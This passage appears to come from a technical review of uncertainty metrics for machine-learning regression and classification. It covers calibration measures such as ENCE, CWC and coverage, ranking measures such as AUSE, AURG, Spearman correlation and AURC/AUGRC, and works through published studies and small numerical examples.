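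To compare metrics with different units, they divided each one by its average over the datasets and then compared how the metrics ordered the datasets. The four proper scores, the RMSE and sharpness gave similar orders and formed one cluster. The Kuleshov score, the average coverage error and the QCE formed a second cluster with a different order. On one dataset, the ensemble was highly reliable according to the proper scores but worst of all according to the coverage measures. The PICP, the coverage width-based criterion, the ENCE and the UCE matched neither cluster. The synthetic datasets gave the same clusters, so noise in the data doesn't explain them.

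Wibbeke and colleagues attribute the clusters to how the metrics work, since the coverage measures use a set of levels or bins and the proper scores evaluate the whole distribution. But RMSE, which doesn't use σ, and sharpness, which doesn't use the outcomes, also fall in the cluster of the proper scores. All six metrics in that cluster grow with the size of the errors or of the predicted uncertainties, so they mainly order the datasets by difficulty. Coverage has no unit and doesn't depend on difficulty. An ensemble that makes small errors and predicts an even smaller σ has a good CRPS and poor coverage, and both numbers are correct.

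### Recalibration judged by different metrics

For each real dataset, Wibbeke and colleagues then applied four recalibration methods and recorded how much each metric changed, ignoring changes below 3%. One rescales the predicted variances, another remaps the predicted cumulative probabilities, and two fit more flexible corrections. For nearly every combination of dataset and method, at least one metric improved while another got worse. An author could therefore make almost any method look successful by choosing the metric after seeing the results.

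The 3% threshold makes the metrics look more contradictory than they are, because it is far stricter for some than for others. If the errors are normal and the model is unbiased, stating s times the true σ multiplies the expected CRPS by

√(2(1 + s²)) − s.

For s = 0.9 this is 1.003, so correcting a σ that is 10% too small lowers the CRPS by only 0.3%. The CRPS reaches the threshold only if σ is about a third too small or 40% too large. The same correction lowers the ENCE from 0.11 to the level expected by chance. Wibbeke and colleagues find that proper scores often barely change after recalibration, which is what a correct score should do.

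The opposite problem affects the measures that are close to zero for a good model. If the ENCE is 0.05, a 3% change is 0.0015, which is well within chance variation. A relative change in the NLL has no fixed meaning, because the NLL can be zero or negative and depends on the unit of the target.

### The coverage width-based criterion

In a final experiment, Wibbeke and colleagues damaged predictions on purpose and checked which metrics got worse. They found the ENCE and the coverage width-based criterion (CWC) the most dependable. Khosravi and colleagues proposed the CWC in 2011, because a model can reach any PICP by making its intervals wide enough. The CWC combines coverage and width:

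CWC = NMPIW · (1 + 1{PICP < λ} · e^(−η(PICP − λ))),

where NMPIW is the average interval width divided by the range of the target, λ is the nominal level, and η sets the penalty for low coverage. Khosravi and colleagues suggested η = 50.

Suppose the distances to the cars span 80 metres and the 95% intervals are 8 metres wide on average. The CWC is then 0.10 if coverage is 95% or more, 0.26 at 94% and 1.32 at 90%. It doubles as soon as coverage falls below 95%, which happens by chance on about half of all test sets for a calibrated model. Wibbeke and colleagues also mention that the user has to choose η, and that the CWC checks only one coverage level and can miss opposite errors that cancel.

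The CWC can also give worse intervals a better score. *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction* (2026) argues that coverage and length are inherently limited as measures of interval quality. For example, if σ is 1 metre for 98% of the photographs and 20 metres for the difficult 2%, correct 95% intervals are 5.4 metres wide on average. A model that gives the difficult photographs zero-width intervals and slightly widens the others also reaches 95% coverage, with an average width of 4.2 metres. Its CWC is 22% lower, although its intervals for the difficult photographs never contain the true distance.

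### What the planted errors show

Since nobody knows the true uncertainty of real predictions, Wibbeke and colleagues created predictions with a known one. For each true value y in the real datasets, they chose a σ and drew the prediction from a normal distribution with mean y and standard deviation σ. They then introduced an error in one of four ways:

| Planted error | Main result |
|---|---|
| Multiply every σ by 0.9 | Coverage measures got worse consistently; proper scores generally changed by less than 3% |
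| Multiply σ by factors from 0.9 to 1.1 | Mixed; some coverage measures improved |
| Multiply every prediction by 0.9 | Among the proper scores only the NLL reliably got worse; others improved |
| Multiply predictions by 0.9 to 1.1 and σ by 1.1 to 0.9 | NLL, CWC, ENCE and UCE got worse most reliably; about half of the coverage measures improved |

Wibbeke and colleagues repeated the fourth test 100 times. The CWC got worse most often, followed by the ENCE and then, slightly less often, the UCE. Detection rates were lowest on the smallest datasets, which had 164 and 206 cases. They recommend the ENCE for general use because it needs no penalty setting and checks cases with different σ separately. They advise using at least 500 to 1,000 test cases with about ten bins.

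The test in which every prediction shrinks by 10% has a flaw. Because the predictions scatter around the true value, shrinking them also reduces the scatter. The expected squared error of a prediction changes from σ² to

0.81σ² + 0.01y²,

which is smaller if y² is below 19σ². Averaged over a dataset, shrinking lowers the squared error whenever the mean of y² is less than 19 times the mean of σ². With the σ that Wibbeke and colleagues used, and a target whose range R is large compared with 1, this holds if the root-mean-square of the target is below about 0.3R. Targets spread evenly from −R/2 to R/2 just meet the condition, and so do targets with many values near zero and a few large ones. Targets spread evenly from 0 to R don't.

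Where y is close to zero, shrinking lowers the squared error by 19% and the CRPS by 10%. It also leaves σ 11% too large, which raises the ENCE to 0.1. Wibbeke and colleagues conclude that the proper scores wrongly improved when the predictions were damaged, but on such data the predictions did improve and only their calibration got worse.

Another feature of the design favours the metrics that came out best. The σ of each case is the sum of a constant part and a random part that is just as large. For targets with a large range, this sum is negative in up to one case in six, and Wibbeke and colleagues replace it with a tiny positive constant. In these cases the model predicts the true value almost exactly and states almost no uncertainty, so if all predictions move by up to 10%, these end up many σ away from the true value. The NLL and the ENCE can then become very large because they divide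 by the stated variance or its root. Coverage can fall from 95% to about 80%, which multiplies the CWC by more than 1,000. Real models rarely behave like this, so part of the advantage of these three metrics may come from the simulation.

The results also depend on the definition of calibration. Wibbeke and colleagues call a model calibrated if its predictions are accurate and its uncertainties correct, and two of their four planted errors change the predictions. This favours metrics that react to the size of the prediction errors. If a model's predictions get worse and its σ grows to match, it remains calibrated by this report's definition but not by theirs.

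Finally, they counted how often a metric got worse after damage, but not how often it got worse without damage. The simplest test, with every σ too small by 10%, has none of these problems, and there the coverage measures did as well as any other measure.

### The ENCE of a calibrated model is not zero

Like a classifier's binned ECE, a calibrated model's ENCE is positive on any finite test set because of chance differences within bins. In a bin of k cases with normal errors, the relative difference between the RMSE and the stated σ has a standard deviation of about 1/√(2k). Its average absolute value is √(2/π) times that standard deviation, or about 1/√(πk). With n cases in M bins, k is n/M, so the expected ENCE is √(M/(πn)), as given in the previous section.

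Pascal Pernot showed this growth with the square root of the number of bins in *Properties of the ENCE and other MAD-based calibration metrics*. On 5,000 simulated cases from a calibrated model, the ENCE was about 5% with 36 bins. When the stated σ was clearly wrong, the number of bins hardly affected the ENCE, because all the bins deviated in the same direction and the ENCE measured the actual calibration error. As σ approached the correct value, the ENCE came to reflect mostly chance, so it is least reliable for well-calibrated models, as is the binned ECE.

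*Validation of ML-UQ calibration statistics using simulated reference values* (Pernot, 2024) extended the simulations to different test set sizes and error distributions. For normal errors, the ENCE of a calibrated model was 0.56√(M/n), matching the formula. For errors from a Student's t distribution with six degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails, it was 0.004 + 0.779√(M/n). The next table applies both results and adds how far, on average, the coverage of a calibrated model's 95% intervals is from 95%.

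| Test cases | Bins | ENCE, normal errors | ENCE, heavy-tailed errors | Distance of coverage from 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 | 0.080 | 0.114 | 0.008 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.056 | 0.082 | 0.005 |
| 5,000 | 10 | 0.025 | 0.039 | 0.002 |
| 5,000 | 50 | 0.056 | 0.082 | 0.002 |

A σ that is 10% too small gives an ENCE of 0.11 with unlimited data, but a calibrated model also averages 0.11 on 500 cases with heavy-tailed errors. The recommended 500 to 1,000 cases is therefore at the lower end of what is useful, and two ENCE values are comparable only if they come from test sets of the same size and use the same bins.

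One possible remedy is to simulate the ENCE that a calibrated model would get. The evaluator keeps each case's stated σ, repeatedly draws artificial errors from these values, and compares the average simulated ENCE with the observed one. Pernot found that the result depends on the distribution chosen for the errors. For a linear model of diffusion data with 2,040 cases and 20 bins, the observed ENCE was 0.097, with a 95% bootstrap interval from 0.074 to 0.101. Normal errors would give 0.058, which is outside the interval, so the model appears miscalibrated. Student's t errors would give 0.083, which is inside the interval, so the model passes. For most real datasets, the correct distribution is unknown.

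Pernot's other remedy needs no such assumption. The evaluator computes the ENCE for many values of M, the number of bins, plots it against √M, and extends a straight line back to M = 0, where the contribution of chance disappears. If the 95% confidence interval of this intercept contains zero, the data are compatible with calibration. *Stratification of uncertainties recalibrated by isotonic regression* (2023) advises keeping at least 30 cases in each bin and leaving out very small values of M if their results depart from the line.

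For a model that predicts the energies of 13,885 molecules, the original researchers reported an ENCE of about 5% with 15 bins and called it low. The intercept was 1.9%, smaller but still significantly above zero. For two recalibrated models of materials, the intercepts were 6% and 7%. But the ENCE values for different numbers of bins come from the same test cases, so they aren't independent, and an ordinary regression probably makes the intercept's interval too narrow.

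### Heavy-tailed errors

A few very large errors can affect the measures even with thousands of test cases. Pernot (2024), in *Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions*, compared two ways of testing whether the stated σ is right on average. The first is the relative gap between the root of the mean predicted variance and the RMSE, which amounts to a signed, single-bin ENCE. The second is the mean squared error after each error is divided by its σ, which is the square of Laves and colleagues' recalibration factor. For a calibrated model, the gap should be 0 and the mean 1.

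Both tests follow from the same assumption, but they gave different answers for five of nine published sets of chemical predictions. They agreed on only 14 of 33 further datasets of materials properties. They disagree mainly because a few cases with a very large σ can dominate the mean predicted variance but contribute little once the errors are divided by σ. After Pernot removed the 5% of cases with the largest σ, agreement between the tests clearly improved on three of the five datasets. The other two had so many extreme errors that neither test was reliable.

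Bootstrap confidence intervals don't solve the problem. In Pernot's simulations of calibrated predictions, with 5,000 cases each, the 95% intervals of either statistic contained the correct value only about 65% of the time under the heaviest tails. The intervals can also be too wide to be useful. In one of the 33 datasets, five extreme errors among 5,905 cases raised the mean of the squared scaled errors to about 820, when it should be 1, but the interval was so wide that the model still passed.

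The ENCE sorts cases by σ, which limits the effect of a few very large σ values to the last bins, but extreme errors can occur in any bin. Wibbeke and colleagues removed outliers from every dataset before training, so their benchmark can't show how much these extremes matter. Their preference for the ENCE is therefore based on cleaner data than many users have.

Coverage is a better choice when errors have heavy tails, because each error counts only once, however large it is. Pernot (2024), in *On the good reliability of an interval-based metric to validate prediction uncertainty*, recommends counting how many true values lie within 2σ of the prediction. If σ is correct, the share is 95.4% for normal errors, 95.0% for Student's t errors with six degrees of freedom and 95.3% with four, so the evaluator hardly needs to know the distribution. In a large collection of molecular datasets, 20%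 more datasets could be tested with this check than with the mean of the squared scaled errors. Like all pooled coverage, it can miss σ values that are too small in one place and too large in another, because they can cancel. Pernot therefore also applies it within groups of cases.

The kernel calibration error, described by Widmann, Zachariah and Lindsten (2022) in *Calibration Tests Beyond Classification*, uses neither bins nor levels. It pairs each predicted distribution with the true outcome, and then with an outcome drawn from that prediction. If the model is calibrated, the two collections of pairs follow the same distribution. The error measures how far apart they are, using a function that the evaluator chooses to rate how similar two pairs are. In one example, a straight line with normal errors was fitted to 100 points. On 50 new points its quantiles looked nearly calibrated, but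 the paper's test rejected calibration at the 5% level. The method covers the whole distribution and any type of target, but the value of the error depends on the chosen function and has no simple unit, so it is better suited to testing calibration than to describing how large the miscalibration is.

### An applied study from 2026

*Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (Tolloso, Bacciu and Bonati, 2026) reports the RMSE, the ENCE, the NLL and two ranking metrics for the same ensembles of ten networks, which predict a molecule's energy from the positions of its atoms. One version trained only on 5,000 accurate energies that take a lot of computation, and another trained first on 50,000 that take less. The researchers repeated the experiment on five splits of the data and tested the ensembles on arrangements of atoms like those in training and on others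 with higher energy. The table shows the results after training. The rank correlation compares the order of the stated variances with the order of the squared errors, and a value of 1 means the orders match perfectly.

| Training | Test set | ENCE | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate energies only | Similar energies | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| Accurate energies only | Higher energies | 1.64 | 0.56 |
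| Cheaper energies first | Similar energies | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Cheaper energies first | Higher energies | 2.97 | 0.64 |

On the higher energies, the ENCE was about four to seven times as high, while the ranking improved. Extra training on energies that take less computation to calculate also reduced the RMSE on every test set but made the ENCE on the higher energies worse. With 5,000 test cases and 15 bins, chance would add only about 0.06 to the ENCE of a calibrated model with normal errors, so chance does not explain these disagreements between the metrics. The two ranking metrics largely agreed with each other. The best time to stop training was also similar by NLL and by ENCE. For the ensembles with extra training, the NLL on validation data was lowest after one to three passes through the accurate energies, and the ENCE was lowest near the start of this stage and then rose.

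Tolloso and colleagues compute the ENCE from variances instead of their square roots, so readers can't compare their values directly with those of Levi and colleagues. If every σ is half the true value, the square-root version gives 1 and the variance version gives 3, so an ENCE of 2.97 would mean errors about twice as large as stated if the mistake were the same in every bin. In each split, they also excluded 13 to 16 of the 5,000 higher-energy cases because the atoms in those cases were closer together than any in training, and a single such case could dominate the RMSE or the ENCE of a bin.

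Recalibration on data similar to the training data lowered the ENCE at similar energies from 0.44 to 0.20 and from 0.43 to 0.15. At higher energies, it raised the ENCE from 1.64 to 6.42 and from 2.97 to 8.11. The recalibrated variances couldn't exceed the largest value fitted on the validation data, and the errors at higher energies were larger than that. The rank correlations changed by less than 0.01.

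## What do sparsification curves and other ranking metrics measure?

Ranking metrics depend only on the order of the predictions by uncertainty. Recalibration hardly changed that order in the work of Tolloso and colleagues, so it barely affected the rank correlations.

### Sparsification plots and AUSE

The most common ranking metric for regression comes from research on optical flow, the apparent motion of each pixel between two video frames. An optical flow network makes a prediction for every pixel, and some predictions, such as those in the shadow of a car, are much worse than others. Since at least 2006, researchers have used sparsification plots to check whether a model's uncertainty is highest where its predictions are worst. They remove the most uncertain pixels step by step and plot the average error of those that remain. In *Uncertainty Estimates and Multi-Hypotheses Networks for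 Optical Flow*, Ilg, Çiçek and colleagues (2018) show a network whose average error halves when the most uncertain 20% of pixels are removed.

No curve can fall faster than the oracle, which removes the pixels with the largest actual errors first. Each model makes its own errors and so has its own oracle, which means that two models' sparsification curves aren't directly comparable. Ilg and colleagues therefore subtract each model's oracle from its curve and call the difference the sparsification error. The area under it is the AUSE:

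1. Compute the error of every prediction, and sort the predictions by stated uncertainty.
2. Remove a growing fraction α of the most uncertain predictions, and record the mean error of the rest each time.
3. Do the same after sorting by actual error, which gives the oracle.
4. Subtract the oracle from the model's curve, divide by the mean error of all predictions, and average over α.

Kristoffersson Lind, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep regression*, found only informal descriptions of the AUSE and wrote down a formula:

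AUSE = ∫₀¹ [MAE(S_U(α)) − MAE(S_E(α))] / MAE(S) dα.

MAE is the mean absolute error, and S is the whole test set. S_U(α) is S without the fraction α of points with the highest uncertainty, and S_E(α) is S without the fraction α with the largest errors.

Sorting requires a single uncertainty value per prediction. An optical flow prediction has a horizontal and a vertical part, each with its own variance, so *Probabilistic Pyramidal Optical Flow via Iterated Extended Kalman Filtering over Image Resolutions* (2026) adds the two variances to get one number per pixel.

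### A five-point example

Suppose the distance model's errors on five photographs are 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 5 metres, and its predicted σ values are 0.2, 0.4, 0.3, 0.8 and 1.0 metres.

| Predictions removed | Errors the model keeps | Mean | Errors the oracle keeps | Mean | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 5 | 2 | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.25 | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.25 | 0 |
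| 2 | 0.5, 1, 1.5 | 1 | 0.5, 1, 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5, 1.5 | 1 | 0.5, 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The average gap is 0.05 metres, and dividing it by the mean error of 2 metres gives an AUSE of 0.025. The σ values rank the errors almost perfectly. The only mistake is that the error of 1 metre has a larger σ than the error of 1.5 metres. Yet every error is at least 2.5 times its σ, and no 95% interval contains the true distance.

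Swapping two neighbours in the order moves one point of the curve by the difference between their errors divided by the number of predictions still in the set. In the example this is 0.5/2 = 0.25. If the model had instead swapped the errors of 2 and 5 metres, the gap would be 3/4 = 0.75, and the AUSE would be 0.075. The AUSE therefore depends mainly on how well a model identifies its largest errors.

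### Why rescaling σ leaves the AUSE unchanged

Suppose we replace every σ_i by h(σ_i), where h is a strictly increasing function such as doubling, squaring a positive σ or taking its logarithm. The predictions keep the same order, including ties, so sparsification removes the same ones at every α and the model's curve doesn't change. The oracle curve and the mean error don't depend on σ, so the AUSE doesn't change either.

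The proof covers any metric that uses σ only for sorting. With such a metric, the uncertainty needn't be in metres or be a standard deviation, and can be any score that tends to be higher for worse predictions.

### Why zero is usually out of reach

A model scores zero only if it sorts its predictions by their actual errors, including the part that is due to chance. Suppose all errors come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A model that predicts this distribution correctly gives σ = 1 for every case, so the order of removal is arbitrary. On average, its curve stays at the mean absolute error, √(2/π), or 1 after dividing by that error.

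When the oracle has kept a share c of the cases, they are the ones with an error of at most t, where c = 2Φ(t) − 1. Their mean absolute error is

(2/c) ∫₀ᵗ z φ(z) dz = √(2/π) · (1 − e^(−t²/2)) / c,

where φ is the standard normal density. After division by √(2/π), the oracle's curve is (1 − e^(−t²/2))/c. It equals 0.82 when 90% of the cases remain, 0.41 at half and 0.08 at 10%. Numerical integration over c from 0 to 1 gives an area of 0.43, so

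AUSE ≈ 1 − 0.43 = 0.57.

Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues measured 0.59 for the true distribution on 1,000 test points, which is within chance variation. The floor depends on the shape of the errors. The same calculation gives 0.50 for uniform errors and π²/6 − 1, or 0.64, for Laplace errors.

The floor is lower if the size of the noise varies and the model predicts it correctly. If σ is 1 metre for half of the photographs and 4 metres for the other half, a model that predicts these values has an AUSE of about 0.25, compared with 0.67 for random removal. The model's AUSE is still far from zero because a photograph with σ = 4 metres often has a small error by chance. AUSE can therefore differ between two datasets just because the errors in one are more predictable.

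AUSE has no fixed upper limit either (*Neuromorphic Monocular Depth Estimation with Uncertainty Modeling*, 2026). In the worst case, one of n predictions has all of the error and the lowest estimated uncertainty. The AUSE is then close to ln n, and it reaches about 7.5 with 1,000 predictions.

### Choices that change the number

Which uncertainty method ranks errors better can depend on whether an evaluator averages absolute errors, squared errors or errors relative to the true value. *On the uncertainty of self-supervised monocular depth estimation* (Poggi, Aleotti and colleagues, 2020) compared ways of attaching uncertainty to networks that estimate distance from a single image. One takes the difference between the estimates for an image and for its mirror image. Another switches off random connections in the network and measures how much the estimates vary. The mirror method ranked the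 errors better by relative error (AUSE of 0.044 against 0.065) but worse by RMSE (2.86 against 2.57 metres). The reversal remains after dividing each value by the method's overall error. *SLURP* (Yu, Franchi and Aldea, 2021) includes the error measure in the metric's name, as in "AUSE-RMSE", which avoids confusion.

Pixels can be sorted within each image or across the whole dataset. Ilg and colleagues sorted them within each image, scaled the image's overall error to 1 and averaged the curves over the images. They mention that this gives easy images as much weight as hard ones. Suppose σ is 1 metre everywhere in a clear image and 4 metres everywhere in a foggy one, and the model predicts both correctly. Sorting within each image gives an AUSE of 0.57, because a constant σ can't rank the pixels. Sorting all the pixels together gives an AUSE of 0.25, because σ is larger in the foggy image,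 where errors tend to be larger. In the experiments of Ilg and colleagues, the choice changed the shape of the curves, but the same network came out best.

If the errors aren't divided by their mean, the AUSE has the same unit as the target, and doubling all errors doubles it. A raw AUSE therefore also rewards accuracy. Ilg and colleagues normalized their errors. On an animated film, they found a network with a larger average error than ProbFlow, an older method (2.58 versus 1.87 pixels), but a better ranking (AUSE of 0.117 versus 0.162). The optical flow paper from 2026 uses the raw AUSE and sorts over the whole dataset, so its values aren't comparable with these.

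The step size matters less. Poggi and colleagues removed 2% of the pixels at a time and Yu and colleagues 5%.

### AURG, the gain over random removal

An AUSE of 0.5 can be good on one dataset and worse than random on another. Poggi and colleagues therefore added the area under the random gain (AURG), which is the area between the model's curve and the curve for random removal. The random curve is flat on average. In the five-point example, it stays at 2 metres and the model's curve averages 1.15 metres, so the AURG is 0.85 metres, or 0.425 after normalization. A model with the same σ for every case has an expected AURG of zero.

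A negative AURG means that discarding the most uncertain predictions first removes less error, on average, than discarding predictions at random. Poggi and colleagues measured an AURG of −0.74 metres, using RMSE, for an ensemble of eight networks that had learned depth from single-camera video.

For one set of predictions, AUSE and AURG always add up to the area between the random curve and the oracle curve. This sum depends only on the errors, so reporting AURG alongside AUSE adds information about the errors but not about how well the uncertainty estimates rank them. Dividing AUSE by the sum gives a score that is 0 for the oracle and 1 for random removal.

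Samra, Hsu and colleagues (2026) use such a scale for reconstructions of the Sun's outer atmosphere in *Image Fidelity Is Not Field Fidelity*. They trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting points and used the spread of their density estimates as the uncertainty. On noisy data, this scored 0.27, compared with 0.52 for a baseline that treats places with weak emission as uncertain. When the reconstruction assumed too much silicon, the score rose to 0.93, because the networks shared the resulting error and their spread couldn't reveal it.

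The rescaled score is easier to read than the AUSE, but it doesn't remove the floor. With noise of constant size, the true distribution scores 1, the same as random removal. In the example with σ values of 1 and 4 metres, the correct model scores 0.38.

### Spearman rank correlation

Spearman's rank correlation replaces the uncertainties by their ranks, from 1 for the smallest to n for the largest, and does the same with the absolute errors. It is the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks. Without ties,

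ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d_i² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d_i is the difference between the two ranks of case i. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order.

In the five-point example, two cases have ranks that differ by 1, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Swapping the errors of 2 and 5 metres instead would also give 0.9 but would triple the AUSE. Spearman correlation depends on the order of all the errors, including small ones that no user would check. It needs no oracle and always lies between −1 and 1, so it is easier to interpret than AUSE. Even a correct model rarely reaches 1, and its correlation is 0.60 in the case with σ values of 1 and 4 metres.

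*U²Flow* (2026) reports AUSE and Spearman correlation as the two standard measures for optical flow. Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues advise replacing Spearman correlation with AUSE, mainly because they found the correlation unstable on small test sets.

### The risk-coverage curve

For classifiers, much the same curve is called the risk-coverage curve. It is used in selective prediction, where a model answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold and otherwise passes the case to a person or gives no answer. The curve plots the selective risk, which is the error rate among the answered inputs, against coverage as the threshold varies. Coverage here means the share of inputs that the model answers, not the coverage of prediction intervals.

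The area under the curve (AURC) is the average selective risk over all coverages. With N cases sorted from most to least confident,

AURC = (1/N) Σ_k R_k,

where R_k is the error rate among the k most confident predictions. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses this form for language models.

A risk-coverage curve is a sparsification curve read from right to left, with the error rate in place of the mean error. For the absolute errors in the five-point example, the AURC formula gives 1.15 metres, and 1.10 metres for the oracle ranking. The difference of 0.05 metres is the raw AUSE. For classifiers, the corresponding difference is called the excess AURC (E-AURC).

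A model's AURC improves when it makes fewer mistakes and when it is less confident in the mistakes it makes. The AURC is therefore useful for choosing between complete systems. Comparing confidence scores alone requires removing the effect of the error rate, as *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) points out in a study on identifying molecules from mass spectra.

Subtracting the oracle's area doesn't achieve this. If the error rate is r, the oracle curve has no errors until the coverage exceeds 1 − r, and its area is r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r). Random confidence scores have an AURC of r, so their E-AURC is −(1 − r) ln(1 − r). This is 0.09 for an error rate of 10% and 0.31 for 40%, even though the scores are equally uninformative. The usual fix is to divide the E-AURC by its value for random scores, which gives 0 for the oracle and 1 for random scores, like the rescaled AUSE.

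Smaller conventions also affect the AURC. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) integrates from a coverage of 1/n instead of 0, which gives slightly larger values. It also warns that pooling five test folds can give a very different AURC from averaging the folds' AURCs, because each fold's recalibration used a different setting, which put the confidences on different scales. When predictions have the same confidence, their order in the file can change the AURC, so *ShiftGuard* (2026) averages over all orders of the tied predictions.

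### AUROC for detecting errors

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures how well the confidence score detects mistakes. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has lower confidence than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counted as one half. A value of 1 means every mistake has lower confidence than every correct prediction, and 0.5 is chance level.

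The AUROC measures only how well uncertainty separates correct predictions from incorrect ones. It doesn't depend on how many mistakes there are, so a classifier that makes many obvious mistakes can score higher than one that makes a few subtle ones.

In regression, the evaluator first has to decide which errors count as failures. Yu and colleagues call an optical flow estimate reliable if it is less than 2 pixels off. This choice affects the AUROC. In the five-point example, if errors above 1.2 metres are failures, the model orders five of the six pairs correctly and the AUROC is 0.83. If the limit is 1.8 metres, the AUROC is 1.

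### Criticisms of the AURC since 2024

The main dispute concerns mistakes that a model makes with high confidence. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, showed that the AURC is a weighted average of the losses on individual predictions, with the weight

−ln(1 − G),

where G is the share of cases with lower confidence. The weights average 1. A mistake at the median has a weight of 0.69, and a mistake with only 1% of the cases above it has a weight of 4.6. In a sample of 10,000, the most confident prediction has a weight of 9.8.

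Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that this emphasis is excessive. It can give a better AURC to a model that is worse in both accuracy and ranking. The table shows three imaginary classifiers with ten predictions each, where rank 1 is the most confident prediction.

| Classifier | Ranks of the mistakes | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
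|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 10 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.100 |
| B | 5 and 6 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.100 |
| C | 4, 5 and 6 | 0.7 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.165 |

A and B have the same accuracy and AUROC, but A's AURC is twice as high. C is less accurate than A and separates its mistakes from its correct predictions less well, yet it has a lower (better) AURC. A's AURC is high because of a single mistake at rank 1, which makes its selective risk 100% at the lowest coverage and 50% at the next.

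The last column is the repair that Traub and colleagues propose, the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC). At each threshold, it divides the number of accepted mistakes by all cases instead of by the accepted ones. For right-or-wrong errors it has a simple form,

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · acc · (1 − acc) + ½(1 − acc)²,

where acc is the accuracy. It always improves when either the accuracy or the AUROC rises and the other stays the same. Traub and colleagues describe it as the probability that, of two random cases, both are mistakes or the only mistake has the higher confidence. The formula gives half of that probability.

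In a comparison of 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, the three best scores under AUGRC were not the same as under AURC on five of the datasets. On CIFAR-10, one score led on accuracy and AUROC but not on AURC. Four very confident mistakes, out of 446, caused peaks in its curve. Those four images were ambiguous or mislabeled, so the AURC may partly reflect errors in the test data.

*On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) defends the extra weight that the AURC gives to confident mistakes, arguing that they stay accepted as the threshold rises and so escape rejection. But the AUGRC also counts a mistake at every threshold that accepts it. The AURC adds weight only because it divides by the number of accepted cases, which is small at low coverage. The defence therefore holds for systems that will answer only their most confident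 cases, and the malware study focuses on that region. In its experiments, the AUGRC and the E-AURC ranked the methods similarly, with a Spearman correlation of 0.91.

The formula of Zhou and colleagues gives each prediction's exact contribution to the AURC, which answers the complaint in *Trust, or Don't Predict* (2025) that the AURC does not show the role of individual predictions. That paper offers new metrics instead. It is right that two models with equal AURC can distribute their mistakes very differently, but this is true of any single-number metric.

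The AURC with right-or-wrong errors also treats all mistakes as equally bad. *UtilityBench* (2026), a benchmark for language models, considers two systems whose mistakes occupy the same ranks. One system is more confident about the costly mistake and the other about the harmless one. Their selective risk is the same at every coverage, so their AURC and E-AURC are the same. The paper proves that an area based on the cost of each answer can rank two systems in the opposite order from the AURC. The AUGRC also treats all mistakes as equally bad unless the evaluator replaces the error rate with costs, which its definition allows.

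Some systems use two scores, one for doubtful predictions and one for inputs unlike the training data. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) extends the AURC to these systems by setting a threshold on each score. The extended AURC uses the best pair of thresholds at each coverage, so it is never larger than the ordinary AURC, and it can change which method ranks first. It is optimistic because the best pair is chosen using the labels, while a user has to fix both thresholds before seeing them.

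## Why should a calibration error accompany a ranking metric?

Ranking metrics ignore the size of the uncertainties, so they give the same score to a model whose σ values are right and to one whose σ values are all ten times too small. Gustafsson and colleagues pointed out that a model can therefore reach a perfect AUSE while consistently underestimating its uncertainty. They called the AUSE a relative measure and reported an absolute one with it, using the AUCE (the average gap between coverage and nominal level) for regression and the binned ECE for classification.

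The five photographs from the previous section show that a model can rank its predictions well by uncertainty and still be badly calibrated. Their AUSE is 0.025, and it would be zero if the model swapped the σ values of the second and third photographs. None of the ±2σ intervals contains the true distance, with or without the swap. The AUCE is 0.49, just below its maximum of 0.5.

The errors, each divided by its σ, have a root mean square of 3.7. Multiplying every σ by 3.7 brings all five distances inside their intervals and lowers the AUCE to 0.17, but leaves the AUSE at 0.025.

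### Training on synthetic streets, testing on real ones

Gustafsson and colleagues studied how uncertainty methods behave on unfamiliar inputs, which a car encounters whenever the weather or surroundings change. They trained networks only on computer-generated driving scenes and tested them on photographs of real streets.

They compared ensembles of networks trained from different random starting points with MC-dropout, which trains a single network that randomly switches off some of its units, keeps switching them off at test time, and averages several runs on the same input. In both cases, M networks or runs give M means μ_i and variances σ_i², and the combined variance is

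σ² = (1/M) Σ [σ_i² + (μ_i − μ)²],

where μ is the average of the means. The first term is the noise that the networks expect in the data, and the second is their disagreement. If two networks predict 19 and 21 metres, each with a σ of 1 metre, the combined σ is 1.41 metres.

The regression task was depth completion, in which a network predicts the distance at every pixel from a photograph and laser measurements for about 4% of the pixels. The training set had 18,930 synthetic images and the test set had 1,000 real ones. The AUSE, a ranking metric, improved at a similar rate for both methods as M, the number of ensemble members or dropout runs, increased, and ensembles always scored better. The AUCE, which measures calibration error, also improved with M for ensembles but got steadily worse for MC-dropout. Anyone who looked only at the AUSE would conclude that more dropout runs give better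 uncertainties and would miss the worsening calibration.

The formula suggests why. A larger M adds more of the disagreement term to the variance and averages out some of the error in the mean, so the intervals tend to widen relative to the errors. This improves calibration when the intervals are too narrow and worsens it when they are already too wide. If that is what happened, the single networks in the ensembles were overconfident on real streets and the dropout network was underconfident. The AUSE can't distinguish these opposite faults.

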